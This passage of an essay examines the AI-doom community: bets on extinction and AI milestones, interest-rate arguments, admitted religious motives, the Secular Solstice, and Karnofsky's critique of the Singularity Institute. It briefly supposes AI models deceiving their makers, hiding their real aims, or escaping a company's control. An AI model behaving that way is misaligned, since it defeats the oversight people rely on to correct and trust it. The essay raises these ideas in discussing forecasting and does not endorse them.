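Even these figures hold only if he had no cheaper way to get the money. If a bank had lent him $100 at 2% above inflation, he would have owed $129 in 2030 if the world survived, compared with the $200 he owes under the bet. If the world ended, he would owe nothing either way. The loan is the better deal however likely doom is, so anyone who could get one and took the bet anyway must have had another reason. Yudkowsky's stated reason was that he was "trying to exploit Bryan's amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world.

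Caplan's side of the bet reveals equally little about his beliefs. If everyone dies, the $100 would have been no use to him in a savings account either, so the bet is a good deal for him unless he could earn more than 5.5% above inflation elsewhere. He admits this, calling it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has accepted larger bets on worse terms. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) reports giving €10,000 to PauseAI in return for Colbourn's promise of €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. That is a real interest rate of about 21% a year over three years and eight months. Caplan (2026) describes a second bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1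 January 2030. Nobody else had offered to take Yudkowsky's side against Caplan in the nine years between Yudkowsky's bet and this one.

Readers told Colbourn that he could borrow €10,000 and repay perhaps €15,000. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10%, a rate that might rise. He also saw a 50% chance that he would never have to repay the €20,000, which made his expected repayment €10,000, the amount PauseAI had received. But he said his main motive was to show that he was serious and persuade others to worry. One reader thought it slightly bad for people to present a bet as a plain statement of belief when they expect to lose money and gain publicity. The complaint is fair, because the odds of such a bet don't show how likely the bettor thinks the outcome is. Colbourn's willingness to risk €20,000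 is still good evidence that he is sincere, but like Coxon's sacrifice of his shares, it doesn't answer the religion charge.

Caplan finds it telling that he has never met a "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years. For most of the people he has in mind, this is weak evidence. Hubinger gave extinction a 10% chance within ten years. If he is right, a ten-year loan has a 10% chance of never coming due, which is worth only about one percentage point of interest a year. He would be foolish to borrow heavily for that, since he would very probably have to repay everything. The argument is much stronger against someone who is 90% sure the world will end within five years. Ignoring everything else, that person should be willing to pay up to 58% interest a year. Even then, someone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe would have a use for money and a good reputation if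 the attempt succeeded.

### What interest rates imply

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied Caplan's point about borrowing to a whole economy, first in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. The same is true if they expect AI to kill them. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates should rise. Researchers can therefore look for signs that investors expect AI to transform the world without first settling whether the result will be good or fatal.

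In the simplest version of the standard model,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of death + θ × growth

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, ordinary growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, gives 31%. They also checked whether rates really follow expected growth, using bonds that protect investors from inflation in four countries and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89. Higher expected growth did go with higher long-term rates, though they concede that some of this evidence is only a correlation.

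When they wrote, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or investors were badly underestimating it. The first conclusion counts against anyone who thinks explosive growth is nearly certain within a decade. It is much weaker evidence against Hubinger's estimate, which would add only about one percentage point to rates over ten years even if every investor shared it. Government borrowing or a change in inflation policy could easily hide a rise that small.

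Other economists have disputed how rates would respond. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is "not really one thing". If AI only gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. But if it offers something new and valuable, such as another fifty years of life, they may want to save as much as they can. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives. These households have a strong reason to save, yet interest rates can still rise well before any breakthrough. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) restates the original logic and points out that it should apply even to US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

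A believer who thinks investors are wrong can bet against long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. This bet pays as soon as other investors start to worry, which may be years before any catastrophe, and that is a great advantage over a bet with Caplan. If enough investors came to agree with Yudkowsky, real rates could rise above 5.5%, and Caplan would have done better to lend his $100 to somebody else, even if no catastrophe ever happened.

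### Bets on how fast AI would improve

People have found it much easier to bet on what AI will be able to do. In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had defended Karnofsky's essay, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. They staked no money, but in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* Christiano offered "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning that if an AI won gold, observers who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano (16 ÷ 8). If none did, they should trust Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92 ÷ 84).

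In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. Both men had thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it a higher probability. Christiano had said that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's opinion of them much. Most usefully, he had written beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. Few people in this dispute have said in advance how much a result would change their views.

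Scott Alexander's bet on images shows how useful strict terms can be. In June 2022 AI models could paint a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick, but they often put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user wanted it on the fox. Alexander thought that slightly better models would fix this within months. A commenter called Vitor thought it would take something close to human-level intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, one of the ten was right in every detail. Gwern, who wrote the notes on cults, would settle any disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the history:

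| Date | Model | Prompts right, by Alexander's count | What other judges decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | No verdict |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Gwern agreed that he had won |

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months. His readers objected, and professional image raters at Surge, a data-labelling company, found that the llama had no clear bell on its tail and that the basketball was more orange than red. Critics of the movement expect believers to see success where impartial judges see failure, as Alexander did at first, but the bet had written terms and outside judges, and he withdrew his claim. Nearly three years later he won by a wider margin than he needed. Vitor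 had soon realised that allowing ten attempts was too generous, but he didn't try to withdraw from the bet. Alexander also reports that the winning model still made mistakes on a harder prompt with a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven.

Matthew Barnett has been on both sides of this kind of bet. In April 2022 a post on LessWrong argued that there was a more than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against that view. They listed seven milestones:

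- a score above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam questions
- a score above 90% on the MATH competition problems, without a calculator
- a score above 80% on a set of competition-level programming problems
- gold at the Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run using about $1 billion of hardware, or an equally extraordinary amount of computation
- a robot that can reliably wash dishes and put them away at about human speed
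- a Tesla that drives itself 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake

They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of these would happen before 2026. A believer who preferred a 2030 deadline could instead risk $3,000 to win $1,000.

Readers noticed that the offer didn't contradict the post. To take the 2030 bet, a person needed to be 75% sure that at least two milestones would be met, and the post had claimed only a 30% chance of something much more dramatic. Barnett replied that the milestones fell far short of human-level AI, so anyone who expected danger soon should think them easy to reach. Another reader complained that people who expect doom would lock up money for nearly eight years to earn 33%, when an index fund would probably pay more. The same reader thought that offering such bets lets people who expect slow progress show off their calm and makes those raising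 the alarm seem hasty if they decline.

Two people accepted anyway and won. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, more than two years before the earlier deadline, and both paid. Barnett wrote that he and Besiroglu had made "quite poor predictions", partly because they had not looked closely at how quickly AI was improving on the tests they chose. According to one reader's review three years after the offer, AI had met the mathematics and benchmark milestones, but not those for the robot or the car.

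Barnett had changed his mind before he conceded. In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, he wrote that ChatGPT had persuaded him that language models could reason through many steps. He also now thought that companies would probably spend far more on training than he had assumed, and that regulation might cause a shorter delay. His new median date for AI that transforms the economy was 2047. He admitted that he was also influenced by how many other people were changing their minds in the same direction, even after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

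The following month Barnett bet against Caplan. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of Caplan's economics exams, and Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, argued from the outside view that at least 95% of exciting new technologies disappoint. Barnett paid him $500 in advance. If an AI of Barnett's choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams by 30 January 2029, Caplan must return the $500 and pay another $500. Caplan grades the exams, but Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok. One reader warned that somebody who always predicts disappointment will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

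Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have been the fourth-best result in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He suspected that the model had seen his answers online, so he gave it an exam from a new course, and it got the top mark. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he compared himself to doubting Thomas, the apostle who would not believe in the resurrection until he touched Jesus's wounds. He still refused to concede, saying he had a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was making the debt cheaper. The deadline for the full test is more than two years away.

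### What the losers still believe

Caplan, who was known for never having lost a public bet, said that GPT-4's results changed his mind about the technology, but he remained unconvinced about extinction. When he made his second doom bet in 2026, he wrote that he scoffed at the idea.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accept that AI may become very powerful but make the religion charge themselves. They call the methods of Yudkowsky and Soares "more theology than science", because the pair's book relies on parables about hypothetical beings and makes no testable predictions about present systems. If AI models behave well, they write, Yudkowsky can always say that the models are hiding their real aims, just as one could suspect that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. They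 have a stake in the dispute, since their critics say that their work will destroy the world. But Barnett and Besiroglu had lost money on bets about AI progress and changed their minds, so they are hard to dismiss as people who ignore evidence.

Their bets tested only how quickly AI would improve. Someone can concede all seven milestones and still think a company will be able to control the resulting AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano, who disagree about how the last stage will go, looked for other bets but "weren't able to find any clean disagreements" that would be settled before the end of the world. Yudkowsky suggested that the world economy was more likely to double within four years if Christiano was right about gradual progress. Christiano was willing to bet on this, but he noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so any payment to Yudkowsky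 would come just before the money became useless.

Karnofsky's bet with Caplan has a different limitation. Caplan explains in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. These terms suit Karnofsky, who hasn't decided which to expect, but a win wouldn't show that AI had done harm, since it could equally mean that AI had made everybody rich.

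The two could bet on something closer to the dispute, such as whether AI models will deceive their makers in a specified test, or whether a company will lose control of a model for more than a month. Pinker preferred this kind of bet to a debate, though the two could still argue about whether a small deception is a step towards a catastrophe.

Most of these bettors had more to lose in reputation than in cash, so the small stakes matter less than they seem to. Alexander took back his claim about the llama because of the prospect of public embarrassment, not the $100. A worse problem is that people choose their own bets. Anyone who accepts even odds only on things that are 90% likely will build an impressive record by finding overconfident opponents, but will learn little about questions where nobody will take the other side.

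Colbourn at least found someone to bet against him on the main question. If he and Grilo are both alive in January 2028, Colbourn will owe Grilo €20,000. Grilo thought extinction in those years almost impossible, so he will have given survival about twice the probability that Colbourn did. Yudkowsky likewise gave the actual Olympiad result about twice the probability that Christiano did, and Christiano thought that difference was too small to settle much.

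## Insiders who admit religious motives, and the rituals they built

Some critics say that rationalists accept the AI story because it gives them a purpose. A lost bet can show that a belief was wrong, but not why someone wanted to hold it. Some well-known rationalists have admitted to motives of this kind, and one of them started a yearly ceremony that deliberately borrows the form of a religious service. They admit to different motives, and the same motive may make one person too hopeful and another too afraid.

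### "The Powers will be ethical"

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, told a transhumanist mailing list about two web pages that he thought would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". His message, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, mentioned an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

Two weeks later he was defending himself in a thread called "Singularity-worship". In *Re: Singularity-worship* he conceded that his statements must have sounded like pure faith, but said that a long train of thought about goals lay behind them. His argument had four steps:

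1. People want most things for the sake of something else. They cross a room to get a tissue, and they want the tissue to stop an itch.
2. Such a chain should end in a goal that justifies itself. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life and compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused beginning that many theologians identify with God.
3. A mind far beyond ours would question all its goals, and so would look for that one.
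4. If human lives have any objective meaning, such a mind would know it and would not harm us.

He concluded that the Powers, meaning superintelligent minds, "will be ethical and they won't knock us off", and asked whether this was now sufficiently atheist. He added that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He believed human lives did have meaning, and said this belief was "not all faith, but the rest is unpublished".

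Step 2 of the argument relies on a large hope, though not on a god, because a chain of reasons may stop at something a mind happens to want. A mind can also question whether a plan serves its goal without ever questioning the goal, so Bostrom's very capable machine could keep pursuing a bad aim. Nobody on the mailing list could check the part Yudkowsky had not published.

In *Dreams of Transcendence*, a message from September 1999, Yudkowsky openly hoped for "the Apotheosis", or becoming a god, which he described as endless growth for every human being and "life without bound, without end". He reused the passage in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a manifesto for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. The manifesto also welcomed members with religious motives, as long as their beliefs did not affect "the engineering details of navigating to the Singularity".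 It said that anyone who expected the Singularity to trigger Armageddon should mention this at most once. Yudkowsky explained that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic.

The rule is sensible, and defenders of rationalist ritual still rely on something like it, but it did not work for the man who wrote it. His hope that a superintelligence would be good had already affected his engineering, leading him to warn in 1996 against building restrictions into an AI in case they interfered with its ethics.

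By 2000 he was less certain, and listed the possibility that superintelligences would have no reason to be fond of people and would break them up for parts. Yet he thought that even a Singularity that was sure to exterminate humanity "might still be a goal that all of humanity could share", because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age. He therefore wanted to build superintelligence whether it would make people immortal or kill them, so neither forecast could change his plan.

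Yudkowsky was also candid in the manifesto about what the cause did for him. About 150,000 people die every day, he wrote, and because he was working to end all suffering, he could look any victim of it in the eye without the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country. He called this "a nice feeling". He granted that he might be a fanatic but promised not to be "a stupid fanatic", and to keep his sense of humour and his ability to question the cause. Later that year, another member joked that believers in the Singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky replied, in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*, "Wash out your mouth with soap, Grigg! This is not a cult." He said that he had no authority over anyone. Seven years later, in his essays on cults, he explained why such assurances shouldn't comfort people.

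### How hope survived its own discovery

In his September 2008 essay *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky describes where the hope came from. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers who expected famine and thought resources would run out. He grew up seeing history as a long fight between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines. When people said that technology had risks as well as benefits, he thought they wanted applause or were trying to regulate it out of existence.

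In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought that history supported much of this. He cited an estimate that the FDA's slowness prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. But the historical record can contain only mistakes that somebody survived. Pournelle had warned that in space one carelessly sealed pressure suit will kill you. The young Yudkowsky took little notice because in the novels he read, that happened only to minor characters.

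Yudkowsky's confidence first wavered in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, which its enthusiasts hoped would let people build almost anything atom by atom. Others on his side were saying that it would be easy to defend against nanotech weapons, and some had proposed walls of diamond. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear bomb. By the end of the argument, he had realized for the first time that humanity could die out. He decided he had missed this because he was "too emotionally attached to the benefits" he expected from the technology.

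He still planned to build AI as fast as possible, but now he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology. He later wrote that he should have stopped and reconsidered everything he had concluded while the hope was distorting his judgement.

Yudkowsky identified his bias correctly, without prompting from a critic, but for several years this didn't change what he did. Anyone who admits to a religious motive today could also go on acting as before.

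In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes what did change his mind. Until about 2002 he conceded points only when he had to, and each time found new justifications for the old plan. He had come to recommend safety measures in case a superintelligence was not kind, but he was unsure whether one could really fill the universe with paperclips. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen, without thinking or evolving. Comparing the device with human intelligence and natural selection, which also produce unlikely results, he saw that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

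The new idea undermined his old hope. It is easy to imagine a wise machine that reflects on its goals and improves them if intelligence means achieving goals, but if it means steering events towards whatever outcome the machine's design ranks highest, that outcome need not be good. Yudkowsky looked again at the AI he had designed in 1997 and saw that it would have destroyed humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into all-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby's index of these essays, dates the final break to 2003.

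In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, another essay in the series, Yudkowsky says his error was taking "a mysterious view of morality". That is close to what a critic of religion would say, but he concedes it only about his early beliefs, not his present ones. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him whether he was religious. Yudkowsky said no, and recommended that humanity treat religion as he had learned to treat his own mistakes, by saying "Oops" and moving on.

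### Hughes on the habits of millennialists

In 2008, James Hughes, a sociologist and former head of the World Transhumanist Association, made a broader admission in "Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats," a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited. He argued that the ancient expectation of a transformed world also shapes many forecasts that people consider secular and scientific, including those of transhumanists who await the Singularity.

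Hughes didn't think this made the forecasts false, or that people should try to suppress the impulse. Religious millennialists have sometimes pushed reluctant institutions into useful reforms, and he thought people who worry about technological disaster might do the same. But he warned of typical mistakes. Believers may expect a future that is too good or too terrible, exaggerate their own part in bringing it about, or decide that nobody can change it. He recommended constant self-examination.

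These errors come in opposite pairs, which limits the list's usefulness. Yudkowsky was too hopeful in 1996, and his critics now think he is too gloomy. Hughes's account could explain both, so it can't show which way a particular person is wrong unless we know what that person wants. Yudkowsky had also already tried self-examination, and he kept his plan after discovering his attachment to technology.

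### "Here's the Exit"

In November 2022 Valentine, a co-founder of CFAR, published "Here's the Exit" on LessWrong. Valentine accused many readers of playing a game in which players have to feel that they are facing the real danger of AI. Playing it had nearly destroyed Valentine in 2015 and 2016, ending in severe depression and thoughts of suicide. During the game everything felt epic, and even the question of how to deal with rubbish at CFAR's workshops seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive.

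The proposed mechanism is like an addiction. A person has some inner pain, often unrelated to AI, that feels unbearable. Thinking hard about the end of the world distracts from the pain, as drinking does, but also keeps the body in a state of alarm. The person takes the alarm as a sign of how serious the danger is and thinks about it even harder. The cure is to notice bodily feelings, a little at a time, until the person no longer needs a distraction from the pain.

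Valentine was explaining why people dwell on the arguments that AI is dangerous, and allowed that those arguments might be perfectly correct. Valentine's test was that if your heart is pounding but nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect your survival, you are not seeing your situation accurately.

One reader proposed a counterexample to the test. You are locked in a room with a five-digit code on the door, and you will die of thirst in a few days. Trying all 100,000 codes at one a second would take nearly 28 hours, so minutes don't matter much, but the danger is real. Someone replied that this supports Valentine, because a pounding heart prepares you to fight or run, and neither will open the door. So the test can show that panic is useless, but someone who fails it may still be right about the danger.

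Readers disagreed about how many people the essay described. Several recognised themselves, and some wished they had read it years before. One had watched friends compete over who was most worried, each treating greater alarm as a sign of greater intelligence. Others said their experience was nothing like this and they still thought AI would probably kill everyone. One of them would much rather have spent life building new things than preventing a disaster, and was disappointed that circumstances hadn't allowed it. These replies refute any claim that belief in AI catastrophe always serves an emotional need, but they can't show how common the need is, because anyone who had it would also deny it.

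The essay is weakest in how it treats disagreement. Valentine wrote that the urge to ask "but what about the real AI problem?" comes from the addiction, which turns an ordinary objection into a symptom. One critic noted that the same reasoning would work on a Red Sox fan. A calm believer cannot prove the diagnosis wrong. Critics find the same fault in people who treat an AI's good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something.

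Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought many rationalists let fear drive their decisions, but rejected Valentine's view that they must see through the illusion before they can do useful work. He expected that people still struggling with their emotions had done most of history's good work. Another reader said the essay would have been valuable if it had claimed only that some people's terror comes from elsewhere and explained how to tell whether you are one of them.

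Readers suggested ways to test that modest version. One wanted a list of a dozen signs that distinguish people in the game from people who aren't, so that somebody could survey the community. Another proposed giving a research problem to two groups, one in a mood of doom and one sober, to see which made more progress.

### Borrowing from churches on purpose

If people turn to AI catastrophe partly for meaning and company, the community could try to supply those in some other way. Yudkowsky considered how in two essays. In "Is Humanism a Religion-Substitute?" (2008) he argued that awe is not inherently religious. Someone watching a rocket launch may feel much the same as a Christian looking at a nativity scene, and people would still feel this way if religion had never existed. But in a world without religion, nobody would write a hymn to the non-existence of God, and he thought such imitations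 fail because they only copy the outward form of something else. His argument answers the charge about motive by conceding that the emotions may be the same but denying that they were religious to begin with.

"Church vs. Taskforce" (2009) is about the friends, help in a crisis and reason to meet every week that churches give people and many atheists miss. Yudkowsky observed that much else about a church, such as the sermon and the early start, is not what anyone would choose when designing a community from scratch. He preferred "taskforces", groups that meet to do a job and whose members become friends through the work.

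This suggestion is consistent with Brennan's later finding that groups stay saner when they have practical work in the outside world. It also has a drawback. A parishioner who changes her mind about nuclear power can still go to church, but people who work with their friends to save the world may lose those friends if they stop believing that it needs saving in that way.

Raymond Arnold also borrowed religion's outward form. He was a Catholic before he became a humanist, and he said discovering the rationalists "radically expanded my sense of how much sacredness I could feel". In December 2011 he and 19 friends crowded into a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and lightsabers to try out a holiday he had designed, the Secular Solstice. Royster reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday*, written for Interfaith America, that people now hold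 versions of it in several American states, Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Russia. Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, has described his role as that of a "village priest".

### The Berkeley Solstice of December 2025

On 6 December 2025 nearly 500 people filled a music venue in Berkeley for the Bay Area Solstice, which had a live band and a 28-person choir named after Thomas Bayes. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. Arnold had left most of the planning to others for years, but he came back to host because AI was developing so fast. He warned LessWrong readers beforehand that the evening would involve "actually looking at human extinction in nearmode", which means picturing it as a concrete event.

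The ceremony moves from light into darkness and back, and the organisers dimmed the chandeliers a little with each sombre item. Some parts depend on a belief about AI, but others would work for anyone.

| Part of the evening | What happened | Does it assume AI may soon kill everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The audience sang Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life" and "Bring the Light", a song written for Solstices | No |
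| Growing darkness | Arnold told the Cold War story behind the carol "Do You Hear What I Hear?", and another speaker described having a dead friend frozen | No, though cryonics is another disputed belief |
| Darkest point | Arnold gave his "Last Solstice" speech, then came the song "The Last Lifeboat" | Yes |
| Returning light | Songs and speeches, such as "Not Resigned", grew more defiant, and people switched on strings of fairy lights | Only partly |
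| About two hours in | The AI safety researcher Robert Miles read a version of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on nuclear war, rewritten for AI, and members spoke on "Living in a Possibly Doomed World" | Yes |
| Close | Hundreds sang Arnold's "Five Thousand Years", about people travelling beyond the Earth | No, it assumes that humanity survives |

In his Solstice speech, Arnold sat in the dark on the edge of the stage and whispered, his voice breaking, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." He said this could be the last Solstice. Later, Yudkowsky stood up and said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue."

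Arnold didn't say that the world would end within a year, so the fact that it hasn't is only slight evidence against him. But a whisper in a dark theatre affects people differently from a number in a blog post. The audience could only sing or leave. They couldn't ask what the claim was based on, as people can when they hear a figure like "10%".

### Does ritual free the arguments or bind the people?

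A defender of the Solstice can say that people need comfort, company and a way to face death, and will find them somewhere. If they find them openly, at a ceremony that nobody mistakes for an argument, they have less reason to look for them in a debate about AI. Some Solstices also include a recitation that would be unusual in a church, the Litany of Tarski, in which people say they want to believe whatever is true and hope not to become attached to their beliefs.

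A critic can reply that shared singing makes people feel close, and that these people feel close partly because they share a belief. Someone who stops holding it may lose a choir, friends and perhaps an employer. It is also much easier to recite that one would give up a belief than to give it up. Brennan also found that some recruits actively want to be in a cult, and a solemn ceremony in the dark could attract them.

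People who doubt should be able to keep coming and even run the event if the defender is right, but they should drift away if the critic is.

Anna Tchetchetkine, who works in policy at Google, first attended in 2015. She was creative lead of the Bay Area Solstice in 2023 and is a director of the choir. She calls the event "sacred to me, in a way", but she told Royster, "I am not as doomy as Ray". So the community has let someone less pessimistic than Arnold, the event's founder, lead its main ritual, though she also finds doom plausible.

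Jeffrey Heninger is a churchgoing Christian who lives in a rationalist group house and works at an AI safety office. He attended the Solstice in December 2023 because about five people had told him they would be particularly interested in his opinion of it. He then published *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice*, in which he rejected the event's overarching narrative. That people sought his opinion suggests the group can tolerate dissent. But one reply to his post called rejection of faith "an unofficial litmus test for full membership". This is only one person's view, though it suggests that someone can be welcome at the ceremony without being fully accepted as a member.

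People can also practice the ritual without sharing the belief. One group advertised a Solstice on Meetup with the same order of light, darkness and dawn. The dark part covers past struggles and "the very real risks that lie ahead", so a person could attend without having any opinion on superintelligence.

The belief was much harder to avoid in Berkeley in 2025. Amanda Luce, who had worried that the theme would exclude newcomers, wrote afterwards, "That service was for us. It was for the AI Doomers." She meant this as praise, but a critic could fairly describe the service the same way. In Arnold's feedback, a small minority felt "alienated" or "annoyed", while many others found the evening moving or even healing. He wrote to Royster that making AI pessimism the main theme had been important to do once, but that it should not become the main theme of every Solstice: "I don't think it'd actually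 be healthy".

None of these people is an example of someone who stopped believing that AI would probably kill everyone but kept coming. A few such cases would be better evidence for the defender than anything above. Arnold already collects feedback, so he could easily look for them. He could ask people for their p(doom) a week before the ceremony and a month after it, then check a year later whether those whose estimates had fallen came back. If the estimates rose after an evening of songs, which contain no new evidence about AI, he would know that the ritual was affecting the belief.

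### What an admitted motive should change

When someone wants to believe a claim, their belief is weaker evidence for it, though the wish doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a listener puts the chance of some danger at 10%, then learns that a well-informed person has studied the arguments and found them convincing. The listener should raise that estimate by less if the person wanted to be convinced.

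| What the person wanted to find | Chance of being convinced if the danger is real | Chance of being convinced if it isn't | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| That the danger is real | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| That there is no danger | 40% | 5% | 47% |

A warning from someone who wanted the danger to be real should still make the listener take it somewhat more seriously, but much less so than a warning from someone who had hoped to find nothing.

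Yudkowsky's history fits the bottom row better than his critics usually acknowledge. He hoped superintelligence would be kind, built his plans and self-image on that hope, and gave it up for a view he found far worse. The hope he admits to can't explain his present despair, since it should have pushed him toward optimism.

But another of his wishes survived the change. In 2000 he took comfort from working to save the world by building AI quickly, and he has since worked to save it by getting others not to build AI at all. In both versions, superintelligence is coming and will decide everything, and the few people who understand this have the most important job there is. A wish to matter in this way would lead someone to expect AI too soon, exaggerate how decisive it will be, and overrate their own group's projects, but not to prefer doom to paradise. Valentine's account of the thrill of the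 game predicts the same mistakes, as well as an exaggerated sense of danger.

Each motive therefore needs a different check. A person who may want AI to arrive soon should write down predicted dates and score them, as Kokotajlo has done. Someone who may be overrating their own organisation's work should ask people with no stake in it to judge the results. If fear is the problem, it would help to spend some weeks away from the subject, then make the estimate again and see whether it falls.

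The people who made the admissions did only some of this. Yudkowsky did nothing effective in 1998. After changing his mind, he abandoned the plan and went on to teach thousands of readers about bias, a large response to a personal mistake. But he has kept no public scorecard that would reveal a lasting tilt towards importance or doom. Hughes recommended self-examination without giving a procedure. Valentine stopped playing the game, at some personal sacrifice, but gave other people no way to check the diagnosis. Arnold asked his audience what they thought and decided to treat the 2025 theme as an exception, a change anyone can verify at the next Solstice.

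None of them asked people without the motive to make the estimate from scratch. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament came closest, because they chose the superforecasters for their accuracy and not for any concern about AI. The superforecasters were far less worried than the experts, as a critic who suspects the experts' motives would predict. But they also underestimated AI progress, which shows that people with no wish to believe in a danger can still underestimate what leads to it.

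## Inviting criticism, and what it changed

The community often invites criticism of its beliefs from people who don't share them, and sometimes pays for it. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, anyone can post an objection, and readers vote on it. One user counted 490 posts under the Effective Altruism Forum's tag for criticism of the movement. Organisers have held contests with cash prizes for the best criticism, and funders have published frank reviews of groups they support.

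Insiders still control much of the process of inviting and judging criticism. Members' votes show what members think of an objection, contest organisers choose the judges, and a funder may share the beliefs of the group it reviews. We can find out whether the invitations do any good by tracing what people did about particular criticisms.

### Karnofsky's case against the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky, who much later wrote that every view of humanity's future is wild, was at first a careful sceptic of the AI-risk movement. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and first heard the argument about AI. In a 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, was a good place to give money.

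People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the institute. In 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained to LessWrong's readers why GiveWell would not recommend it. The institute wanted to work out how to make a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals fit what humans want, before anybody built a superhuman machine. He made three main objections:

1. **A "Friendly" AI would still be extremely dangerous.** Suppose the institute had a proof that its design was safe, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and knowledgeable people had checked it. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the institute then switched the machine on. Complex plans usually fail, he argued, when nobody can try them out and correct them.
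2. **The institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI.** Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this a "tool". An "agent" would do the same calculation and then act on the result. He thought a superhuman tool would be extraordinarily useful, and could help people learn how to build a safe agent.
3. **The institute's scenario was too specific.** Karnofsky thought that any theory the institute developed would most likely prove irrelevant. Less general AI might change the world first, for example. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet.

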